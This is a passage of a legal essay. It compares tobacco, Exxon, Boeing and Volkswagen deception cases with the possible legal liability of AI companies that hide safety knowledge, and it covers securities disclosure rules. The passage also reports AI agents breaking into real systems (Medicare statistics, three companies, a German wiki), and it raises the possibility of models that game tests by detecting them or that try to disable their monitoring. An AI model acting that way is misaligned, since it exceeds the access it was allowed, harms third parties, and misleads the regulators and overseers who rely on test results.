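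The tobacco companies also argued that their denials couldn't be material because everyone already knew smoking was dangerous and nobody would have believed them. The court said a lie was material if its subject would matter to a reasonable buyer, whether or not the buyer would believe it.

### Free speech and the corrections

The First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech, but not fraud. The tobacco companies relied on a more specific rule, the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects attempts to persuade the government to act. The court held that the doctrine doesn't protect deliberate falsehoods, and distinguished the companies' deceit from "sincere attempts to persuade." The companies petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the government shouldn't be able to punish speech on matters of public concern as fraud, but the justices declined to hear the case in 2010.

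The appeals court also approved the order to publish corrections, because the government may require truthful statements as a remedy for earlier fraud, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. The parties then argued for years over the wording, including a version that would have made the companies admit that they had "deliberately deceived the American public." The court removed that phrase in 2015, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the wording. The ruling rested on RICO, which allows courts to prevent future fraud but not to punish past fraud. In 2017 the court approved milder introductions, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017), and the corrections began appearing that November, 11 years after Kessler's judgment.

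### "I believe that nicotine is not addictive"

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Representative Ron Wyden asked each whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Most said, in nearly the same words, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds instead said that cigarettes didn't meet the classic definition of addiction because they don't cause intoxication. Weeks later, newspapers reported on leaked Brown & Williamson documents, including the 1963 memo calling nicotine an addictive drug.

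Representative Martin Meehan asked the Justice Department to investigate the executives for perjury. The department opened a criminal investigation but ended it in 1999, the year it filed the civil suit, without charging any of them.

The usual explanation for the lack of perjury charges is that the question asked what the executives believed. An executive who testifies that he believes something commits perjury only if he doesn't believe it, so prosecutors would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what each man thought in April 1994. A 31-year-old memo by a company lawyer proves little about that, especially if the executive understood "addictive" in a narrow sense. In the civil case, the government only had to show that its account was more likely true than not, and Kessler could infer what executives knew from their jobs and their companies' research.

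Perjury law also doesn't cover some evasive answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one, which was true, but he didn't mention that he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because his answer was literally true, and said the lawyer should have asked a more precise follow-up question. By that standard, Altman's first answer to Blumenthal in 2023 couldn't have been perjury if what he said about jobs was true, whatever else he feared. To get an answer about extinction risk that could be prosecuted if false, a senator has to ask for the witness's own probability and insist on a reply.

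Congressional testimony is also an awkward basis for a fraud case. Kessler excluded six alleged acts of racketeering because they were testimony to Congress, which she thought the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protected. The appeals court didn't decide whether she was right.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon employed climate scientists from the late 1970s. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. They included every available projection from internal documents and scientific papers.

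Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual ones. On average, the scientists had projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government scientists had.

In public, Exxon cast doubt on climate change. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before. A 2017 article by Supran and Oreskes compared the company's scientific papers and internal documents with its paid newspaper editorials. It found that about 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, while 81% of the editorials expressed doubt about it.

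Exxon replied that people who claim it knew are "wrong in their conclusions" and that its critics had presented ordinary internal debate as a disinformation campaign. The company did publish much of its research in journals, but few drivers or voters read them, and publishing accurate research doesn't excuse denying it elsewhere. A better defense is that scientists' projections don't prove what executives believed. Raymond could have distrusted climate models that later proved accurate. The tobacco ruling suggests that plaintiffs could overcome this defense with evidence that management had accepted the research and used it in planning.

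### Why New York lost in 2019

New York's attorney general sued Exxon in October 2018 over what it had told investors, not over its public statements about climate science. Exxon had told investors that its plans allowed for the cost of future climate regulations, expressed as a price per ton of carbon dioxide. The attorney general alleged that Exxon's planners often used lower prices than the published ones, or none, and that this made its assets look safer than they were. Exxon answered that it used two separate measures, one to forecast global demand for energy and the other to estimate the costs of particular projects.

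New York's securities fraud statute, the Martin Act, gave the state an unusual advantage because it requires neither scienter nor proof that any investor relied on the statement. The attorney general also brought two traditional fraud claims but dropped them at the end of the trial. Justice Barry Ostrager still ruled for Exxon in December 2019. He found no misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor, doubted that investors had based decisions on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away, and noted that no investor had testified to having been misled.

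Exxon has since cited the ruling in its defense against broader accusations, but Ostrager wrote that he was deciding a securities fraud case, not a climate change case. He didn't rule on whether Exxon had deceived the public about global warming. His skepticism about distant costs would help an AI company accused of hiding a small chance of catastrophe decades away, but it would help much less if the company's leaders expected the danger within a few years.

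### Climate deception suits in late 2026

Other governments have based their cases on what oil companies told the public. Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 under its consumer protection law. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the state's recent court filings contain previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

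New York City had less success with a consumer protection suit against Exxon, Shell and BP. Five appeals judges unanimously upheld its dismissal on October 8, 2026, according to *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling* (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, 2026). The city objected to advertisements for cleaner fuels that didn't mention climate change. But it didn't accuse the companies of any expressly false statement, and it assumed in its own case that the public already knew fossil fuels cause climate change, as *Appellate Court Rejects NYC's Greenwashing Claims Against Fossil Fuel Companies* (Legal 500, 2026) explains.

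That ruling seems to conflict with the tobacco decision, in which public awareness was no defense, but the cigarette makers had flatly denied the danger. A lie about an important subject can be fraud even if many people know the truth, whereas omitting something everyone knows doesn't usually mislead anyone.

More than 30 other suits by state and local governments seek compensation for damage from climate change. The most important is by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, which sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court voted five to two to let the suit proceed, according to Reuters' *Colorado top court allows Boulder to sue Exxon, Suncor over climate change* (2025). The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5, 2026. Its decision was still forthcoming on November 20, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*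 (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026).

The justices are deciding whether federal law prevents Boulder from suing under state law, not whether the companies lied. The answer depends largely on whether the suit is about deception or emissions, as the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) explains. States may punish deceptive business practices, but Supreme Court rulings restrict their power over pollution from other states. For this reason, a federal appeals court rejected New York City's earlier nuisance and trespass suit against oil companies, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026).

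At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether federal law should have blocked the states' tobacco suits too. The companies' lawyer replied that those suits involved more traditional claims of misrepresentation and more direct injuries, but Kagan said she was still "waiting to see the distinction" (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder’s climate lawsuit proceed?*). The conservative majority seemed more sympathetic to the companies. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the court could split 4–4, which would let Boulder's suit continue (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). The court could also decide that it is too early to intervene. A broad ruling for the companies could damage more than two dozen similar cases (Aspen Public Radio, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*).

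Not all lower courts have waited. On November 2 an Oregon judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit seeking over $51 billion from fossil fuel companies, according to a press release from the plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026). According to the Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants*, the judge reasoned that the county wanted damages for the companies' deceptions, not for pollution itself. The companies have a separate motion pending under a law against suits meant to silence critics. None of these rulings establishes that the companies committed fraud.

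### Three statements by an AI executive

To win a similar case about AI, a plaintiff would need a factual claim, evidence that the speaker knew or strongly suspected it was false, an audience to whom it mattered, and a law that covers the situation. A traditional fraud suit also requires that the audience relied on the claim. The government had the first four against the cigarette makers. New York couldn't show in 2019 that Exxon had made a misstatement that mattered to investors, and the perjury investigators couldn't easily show what the tobacco executives believed.

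Suppose the head of an AI company tells hospitals that "our models are safe" a week after reading a test report that the model they are buying repeatedly broke out of its test environment. The company would argue that "safe" is vague sales talk, or that it only meant the model rarely gives patients bad advice. The cigarette makers tried a similar defense, saying they had used an older definition of "addiction," and lost because they had used the word to mislead people about how hard it was to quit. The hospitals would have a good case, since they paid for the model and the report described a danger to them. Their case would be much weaker if the report concerned a different model that the company hadn't released. They could also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices without proving scienter.

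Suppose an executive says "I see no extinction risk" in an interview after telling a colleague in an email that he puts the risk at 20%. This is a lie, and the email is better proof of what he believed than any memo was of what the tobacco executives believed. A false report of one's own opinion can count as a false statement of fact, although a special legal test applies to opinions given to investors. But it's hard to say whom he has defrauded. Smokers who believed the industry's denials risked their own lungs by buying cigarettes, whereas buying a chatbot subscription doesn't change the buyer's risk of extinction, so a court might find the lie immaterial to the purchase. The lie might matter most to legislators, but the mail and wire fraud statutes protect money and property, not good lawmaking. The executive would face the most legal risk if he repeated the statement to investors or under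 oath.

An executive who says nothing about extinction makes no claim that could be false, so he hasn't committed fraud, however alarmed he is, unless some other rule requires him to speak. He would lose this protection if he answered only some questions about risk and left a false impression. Hiding test results to support the company's public denials could also make him part of a fraud, as happened in the tobacco case.

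The comparison with tobacco is unfair to AI leaders in one respect, because many of them have warned of the danger themselves, while the cigarette makers agreed to deny theirs and did so for decades. A company could cite its leaders' warnings to argue that it misled nobody by leaving the danger out of its advertisements, as the oil companies in New York cited public awareness of climate change.

The science on AI risk is also much less settled than the science on smoking was. By the 1960s, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted how many died of lung cancer, but nobody has comparable data on AI and extinction. An executive who puts the risk at 20% can truthfully say that he expects humanity to survive, so a plaintiff would have to show that the remark was a misleading half-truth. Proving fraud would be easier if he denied a particular test result.

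An executive's public warnings could also be used against him if he reassured customers. Prosecutors needed internal documents to show that tobacco executives knew smoking was dangerous. But if an AI executive who had put the risk of catastrophe at 20% in interviews told a customer there was none, those interviews would be enough to show that he didn't believe it.

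## Hiding safety knowledge from regulators at Boeing and Volkswagen

Boeing and Volkswagen deceived government agencies whose approval they needed to sell their products, whereas the tobacco companies deceived the public directly. Such agencies can't check everything themselves, so they rely on what the manufacturer tells them. Passengers and drivers rely on the agencies in turn and take fewer precautions because they assume that somebody has checked, so deceiving a few officials can endanger the public too.

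American law treats hiding safety knowledge from regulators as a wrong in itself. Conspiracy to defraud the United States includes any plan by two or more people to obstruct an agency's lawful work by dishonest means. Unlike mail and wire fraud, it doesn't require an attempt to take anyone's money or property.

### What Boeing didn't tell the training evaluators

The facts of the Boeing case come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company, and Boeing accepted those facts as true. The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their position made the nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn that pilots would perform only in certification tests. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

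One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the 737 MAX was airworthy, and a separate group decided how much extra training 737 pilots would need to fly it. Boeing wanted the training group to require nothing above "Level B," which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A stricter level would have required training in full flight simulators and made the MAX less attractive to airlines. Boeing estimated that avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million.

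In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could operate only during the high-speed turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covered nearly all of a normal flight, including takeoff and landing. Boeing told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally granted Level B in August 2016.

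That November the MAX's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. He was right up to that point, but according to the agreement, both men then knew that the evaluators were relying on outdated information, and neither corrected it. A week later Forkner asked the evaluators to delete MCAS from their report, saying it operated outside normal flight, and he asked again in January 2017. They agreed, and pilots' manuals didn't mention the system.

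On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, and killed 157 more.

The FAA's airworthiness group knew about the change, so someone defending Boeing could say that the company had told the agency. The Justice Department counted the group's knowledge in Boeing's favor when it decided that the company didn't need an outside monitor. But that knowledge didn't excuse the pilots, who knew which officials were making the training decision and that those officials had the wrong information.

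### The end of the Boeing prosecution

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a $243.6 million fine equal to the estimated saving on simulator training.

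Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. The charge was wire fraud, so they had to prove that he had schemed to cheat airlines out of money. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The acquittal did not undo Boeing's admissions about his conduct, which had never been binding on him.

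In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the new terms as another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families, and $455 million for Boeing's safety and compliance programs.

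Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal failed to hold Boeing accountable. A federal appeals court rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026, and *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported in May that the court wouldn't reconsider. The case ended without a conviction of Boeing or anyone who worked there.

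The families did win a ruling on causation. According to Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), written by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, O'Connor accepted that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. Cassell could identify the fact Boeing withheld, the officials who needed it, and what they would have done with it.

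### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

American regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs in place on rollers and the driver follows a standard pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel software detected these tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

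A manufacturer must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car in the United States. The application must describe any device that changes how the emissions controls work. Volkswagen left this software out of its applications year after year because its engineers hadn't found a way to meet the American limit with a diesel car they thought enough customers would buy.

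The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, exposed the difference by paying researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit.

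When California's regulators and the EPA asked why Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in tests, its employees gave false technical explanations for more than a year. The company recalled cars for a software update that it presented as a fix, but the update also made the software better at recognizing tests. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models.

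In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in Detroit to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. American judges sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years and another defendant to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences.

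Prosecutors didn't have to identify anyone killed by Volkswagen's excess emissions. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, but nobody could identify the victims. That would be a serious obstacle in a tort suit, but it matters much less when the offense is deceiving the agency responsible for protecting the public.

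### What prosecutors need

Both prosecutions rested on three things:

| | Boeing | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| A submission on which an agency relied | Information for the FAA's decision on pilot training | Applications for emissions certificates |
| Something false or missing | The speeds at which MCAS could operate | The software that recognized tests |
| People who knew | Two technical pilots, by Boeing's admission, though a jury acquitted the one on trial | Engineers and managers who designed the software, approved it or lied about it |

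In both cases, the missing information was a fact about how the product worked. Nobody had to prove how likely Forkner thought a crash was. An AI executive who truthfully reported every test result an agency asked for wouldn't commit this offense by not disclosing that they believed there was a 20% chance of extinction, unless the agency also asked for that.

### Why blame mostly settled below the chief executive

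Specialists usually handle a company's dealings with its regulator, and their messages are the easiest evidence to find. Senior managers can create pressure to deceive without ordering deception or knowing that it happened. One of Boeing's stated aims for the MAX was to avoid simulator training, and in 2014 Forkner wrote that colleagues would blame him for costing the company tens of millions of dollars if it lost Level B. Fraud requires knowledge, so an executive can't be convicted of it just for setting a demanding target.

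Companies also benefit from a narrow account of who was responsible. Boeing said the 2021 agreement was based on the conduct of two former employees, according to Inside Defense. The Justice Department accepted that senior management hadn't facilitated the deception, and cited this as one reason for not requiring an outside monitor. That finding may be correct, but no trial tested it. Shareholders separately sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.

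American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, in 2018, alleging that staff had told him about the emissions cheating in 2014 and 2015. He denies wrongdoing. Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Germany opened in September 2024, but the court halted it within weeks because of his health.

In 2023 a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, of fraud by omission and gave him a suspended 21-month sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. He admitted that after the scandal broke he had recognized that more cars might contain illegal software, but hadn't stopped their sale or told Audi's business partners. Of the convictions in these cases, his comes closest to punishing a chief executive for keeping a suspicion to himself. However, German law punishes such an omission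 only if the person had a legal duty to act, and Stadler's suspicion concerned particular cars that Audi was selling.

Legislatures can make it harder for executives to avoid responsibility. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Food law made him responsible for preventing such violations, even if he hadn't taken part in them. Chief executives of public companies must personally certify financial reports. Requiring AI executives to certify safety filings in the same way would give them a reason to ask what their specialists had left out.

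### False statements to the government about AI

The United States doesn't require frontier developers to obtain a federal license before they release a model, so they file nothing exactly equivalent to an FAA or EPA application. But they still make statements to officials, and the federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers many of them. Under the statute, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the speaker isn't under oath. A statement is material if it could influence the official decision, whether or not it did.

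The statute therefore covers some lies that the mail and wire fraud statutes do not. If an executive who privately put the risk of extinction at 20% told a federal investigator that he thought there was none, he could be guilty even though nobody lost any money. He could lawfully decline to give his estimate instead. Prosecutors would still have to prove what he believed, as they would have had to with the tobacco executives.

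The statute covers statements to Congress only in certain administrative matters and in committee investigations or reviews. It probably wouldn't cover an executive who reassured a senator over dinner. Perjury law covers sworn testimony, but under the *Bronston* decision, a literally true answer isn't perjury even if it misleads.

Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device," but courts generally require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a federal official. He had asked ethics officers whether he could accept a golf trip from a lobbyist, but had not told them everything relevant. Prosecutors argued that asking for advice obliged him to disclose all the relevant facts, but the court found no such duty in the law.

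That ruling matters for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. If its staff ask whether a model has ever tried to disable its monitoring, a company representative who says no, knowing that it has, is probably committing a crime. If the answer was true when given but further training made it false, silence is harder to prosecute unless the agreement or some other rule requires updates. At Boeing, by contrast, Forkner and his colleague were responsible for keeping the FAA's evaluators informed, and Forkner repeated the outdated justification in writing. Section 1001 doesn't apply to statements made only to the UK's AI Security Institute, and British fraud law requires an intention to gain money or property or to cause someone to lose it.

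AI developers' filings with states are closer to what Boeing and Volkswagen submitted, because California already requires large frontier developers to report some risk assessments and incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. But neither state requires approval before a model is released, so an official who received a false report wouldn't be issuing a license based on it.

Volkswagen's software also has a parallel in AI. Company staff have warned that models can learn during training to game their tests. Nobody has to program this behavior deliberately, so there may be no equivalent of Volkswagen's engineers. But if a company knew that a model behaved better when it detected a test, and sent an agency the results without mentioning this, it would mislead officials as Volkswagen did, by letting them believe that the product behaves the same way in use as in tests. Whether that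 was a crime would depend on what the agency had asked and what else the company had a duty to disclose.

### OpenAI and the Medicare files

In 2026 OpenAI waited weeks before telling Australia that one of its experimental agents had broken into the statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The break-in happened on June 18 during internal training, while the agent was working on a question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands and retrieved internal files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

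OpenAI discovered the intrusion during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to documents tabled in Australia's parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

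In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized on September 28 for both the breach and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 that the response "was not good enough," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

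This evidence shows that OpenAI delayed reporting the breach, but not that it planned to conceal it. OpenAI reported the breach voluntarily, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. But the month of waiting didn't produce a reliable account. In the September 10 email, OpenAI's team wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that open a system). By the time of the apology, the company acknowledged that the agent had retrieved some. Nothing suggests that the team knew the email was wrong, but the correction supports Kwon's conclusion that companies should report early and fill in the details later.

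The handling of the email also shows why it matters who receives a disclosure. At Boeing, one part of the FAA knew about MCAS, but the officials who needed the information didn't. In Australia, the notice sat in a general inbox. The government caused some of the later delay itself. A Services Australia official also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

OpenAI wasn't seeking Australia's approval for a product, and Australia was still considering whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a rule because it would set "clear expectations." By then the company had changed its practice and told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

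### Google and the Gemini intrusions

Google told the authorities but not the public about an incident in May 2026. The security firm Irregular was testing a Gemini model against a simulated company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular had left the internet connection open by mistake, and the model got into the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found online. According to Google, the model stopped each time once it identified the systems as real.

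Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July. Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, which gives no date for when it did so. Google confirmed the intrusions publicly on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Google said the intrusions had caused no harm and resembled a "bug bounty" program, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the security startup Corridor, replied that the real problem was models going out of bounds and carrying out actual attacks, as News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports. Cable has the better argument about public disclosure. The three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws, as companies that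 offer bug bounties do. Even without damage, the incident matters as evidence of risk because it showed that a model could leave a test and enter real systems. But Google notified the companies and the authorities, which makes this very different from what happened at Boeing, where information was hidden from the officials making the decision.

In a third incident, OpenAI allegedly stayed silent on purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't address the claim about executives. That claim rests on anonymous testimony, which isn't proof.

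## What investors must be told

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish what could go wrong. Securities law therefore comes closer than tort or fraud law to requiring an AI company to describe its dangers in advance. But the law exists to protect people who might buy the shares, so it covers dangers to their money.

### Which risks a company must describe

Before an initial public offering (IPO), a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, the document investors receive. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the prospectus to discuss "risk factors," the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks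 that would apply to any company, and those that do must put them at the end of the section.

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before they voted to sell their company's assets. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court also described a material fact as one that would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

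That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had falsely denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. The Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and the size of its effect on the company. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect would be large enough. The Court also noted that the company could have answered "no comment."

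### A 1% chance of losing everything

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that makes its shares worthless. The expected loss is $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value. The risk is material because few investors would ignore a 1% chance of losing everything, even though share prices often move by more than 1% in a day. The size of the probability also matters, since a share worth $100 without this risk is worth $99 if the chance is 1% and $90 if it is 10%.

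Deaths outside the company affect this calculation only through what they cost the company in damages, lost customers and new regulation. Once those costs exceed the value of the shares, further deaths don't change the calculation, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

From a purely financial point of view, investors have less use for a warning about extinction than for one about a smaller disaster. If everyone died, an investor would lose her money whether she held the company's shares or a government bond, so the possibility gives her no financial reason to prefer the bond. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's own shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. A disaster that killed a million people and bankrupted the company would leave the government bond intact, which gives her a reason to prefer it.

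A company would be unwise to use this argument to leave extinction out of its prospectus, because evidence that a system could kill everyone is usually also evidence that it could cause a lesser disaster or frighten a government into shutting the company down. A better argument for calling a risk immaterial is that it is far off. The judge in New York's suit against Exxon doubted that investors cared about speculative costs decades away, but Amodei has warned of serious damage within 6 to 12 months.

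### Who is liable for a misleading statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that contained a material falsehood when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove scienter, and they usually don't have to show they read the registration statement.

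The company is liable for a misleading registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors, the officers who signed, and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The chief executive has to sign, so Amodei could be personally liable if Anthropic's statement was misleading.

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 is the main rule for statements outside the registration statement. It covers false or misleading statements connected with the purchase or sale of shares, which can include an interview or an essay on a personal website. Investors must prove scienter, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. *Basic* lets courts presume reliance when shares trade on a well-developed market, because the price reflects the company's public statements. Rule 10b-5 also protects people who buy shares privately,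 so it already applies when OpenAI raises money.

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts. A listed company generally isn't liable to private plaintiffs for a wrong prediction if the prediction came with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbor excludes IPOs, so the statute doesn't protect a forecast in Anthropic's prospectus, though it could protect the same forecast in a later annual report. Judges can still find that an IPO forecast would have misled nobody, given the specific warnings printed around it.

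### Silence and half-truths

The law treats a half-truth differently from a pure omission, which is silence on a subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he tells his parents nothing, that is a pure omission, and if he tells them that he had dessert, that is a half-truth.

Macquarie owned a business that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, effective in 2020, that threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the trend. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission doesn't violate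 the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out something its rules require.

The Court pointed out that Section 11 is stricter because it expressly covers the omission of facts that the rules required the company to state. If an AI company went public without mentioning a known and material danger from its models, investors could sue over the omission itself. If a listed company left the same danger out of its annual report, private investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to find a statement that the omission made misleading.

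Neither rule requires executives to say how likely they think a catastrophe is. Item 105 requires companies to describe the factors that make an investment risky, and companies seldom attach probabilities to them. An investor might well want to know that the chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but a company doesn't have to disclose information just because it is important to investors. It can describe the danger and leave out the number, as long as the description doesn't imply that management thinks the danger is remote.

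### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Companies often state opinions in a prospectus, and the Supreme Court explained when these are misleading in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion can break the law in other ways:

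- The speaker doesn't hold it.
- It contains a false statement of fact, as in "I believe our televisions are the sharpest because we hold the patent," when the company holds no patent.
- It leaves out facts about how the speaker reached it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

If an executive signs a prospectus that says "we believe our safeguards are adequate" but thinks they will probably fail, she has misstated her belief, and an email to a colleague could prove it. The Court added that investors would also have to show that the sentence misled them about the safeguards. The company might answer that "we" referred to its management as a whole, and that everyone else was sincere.

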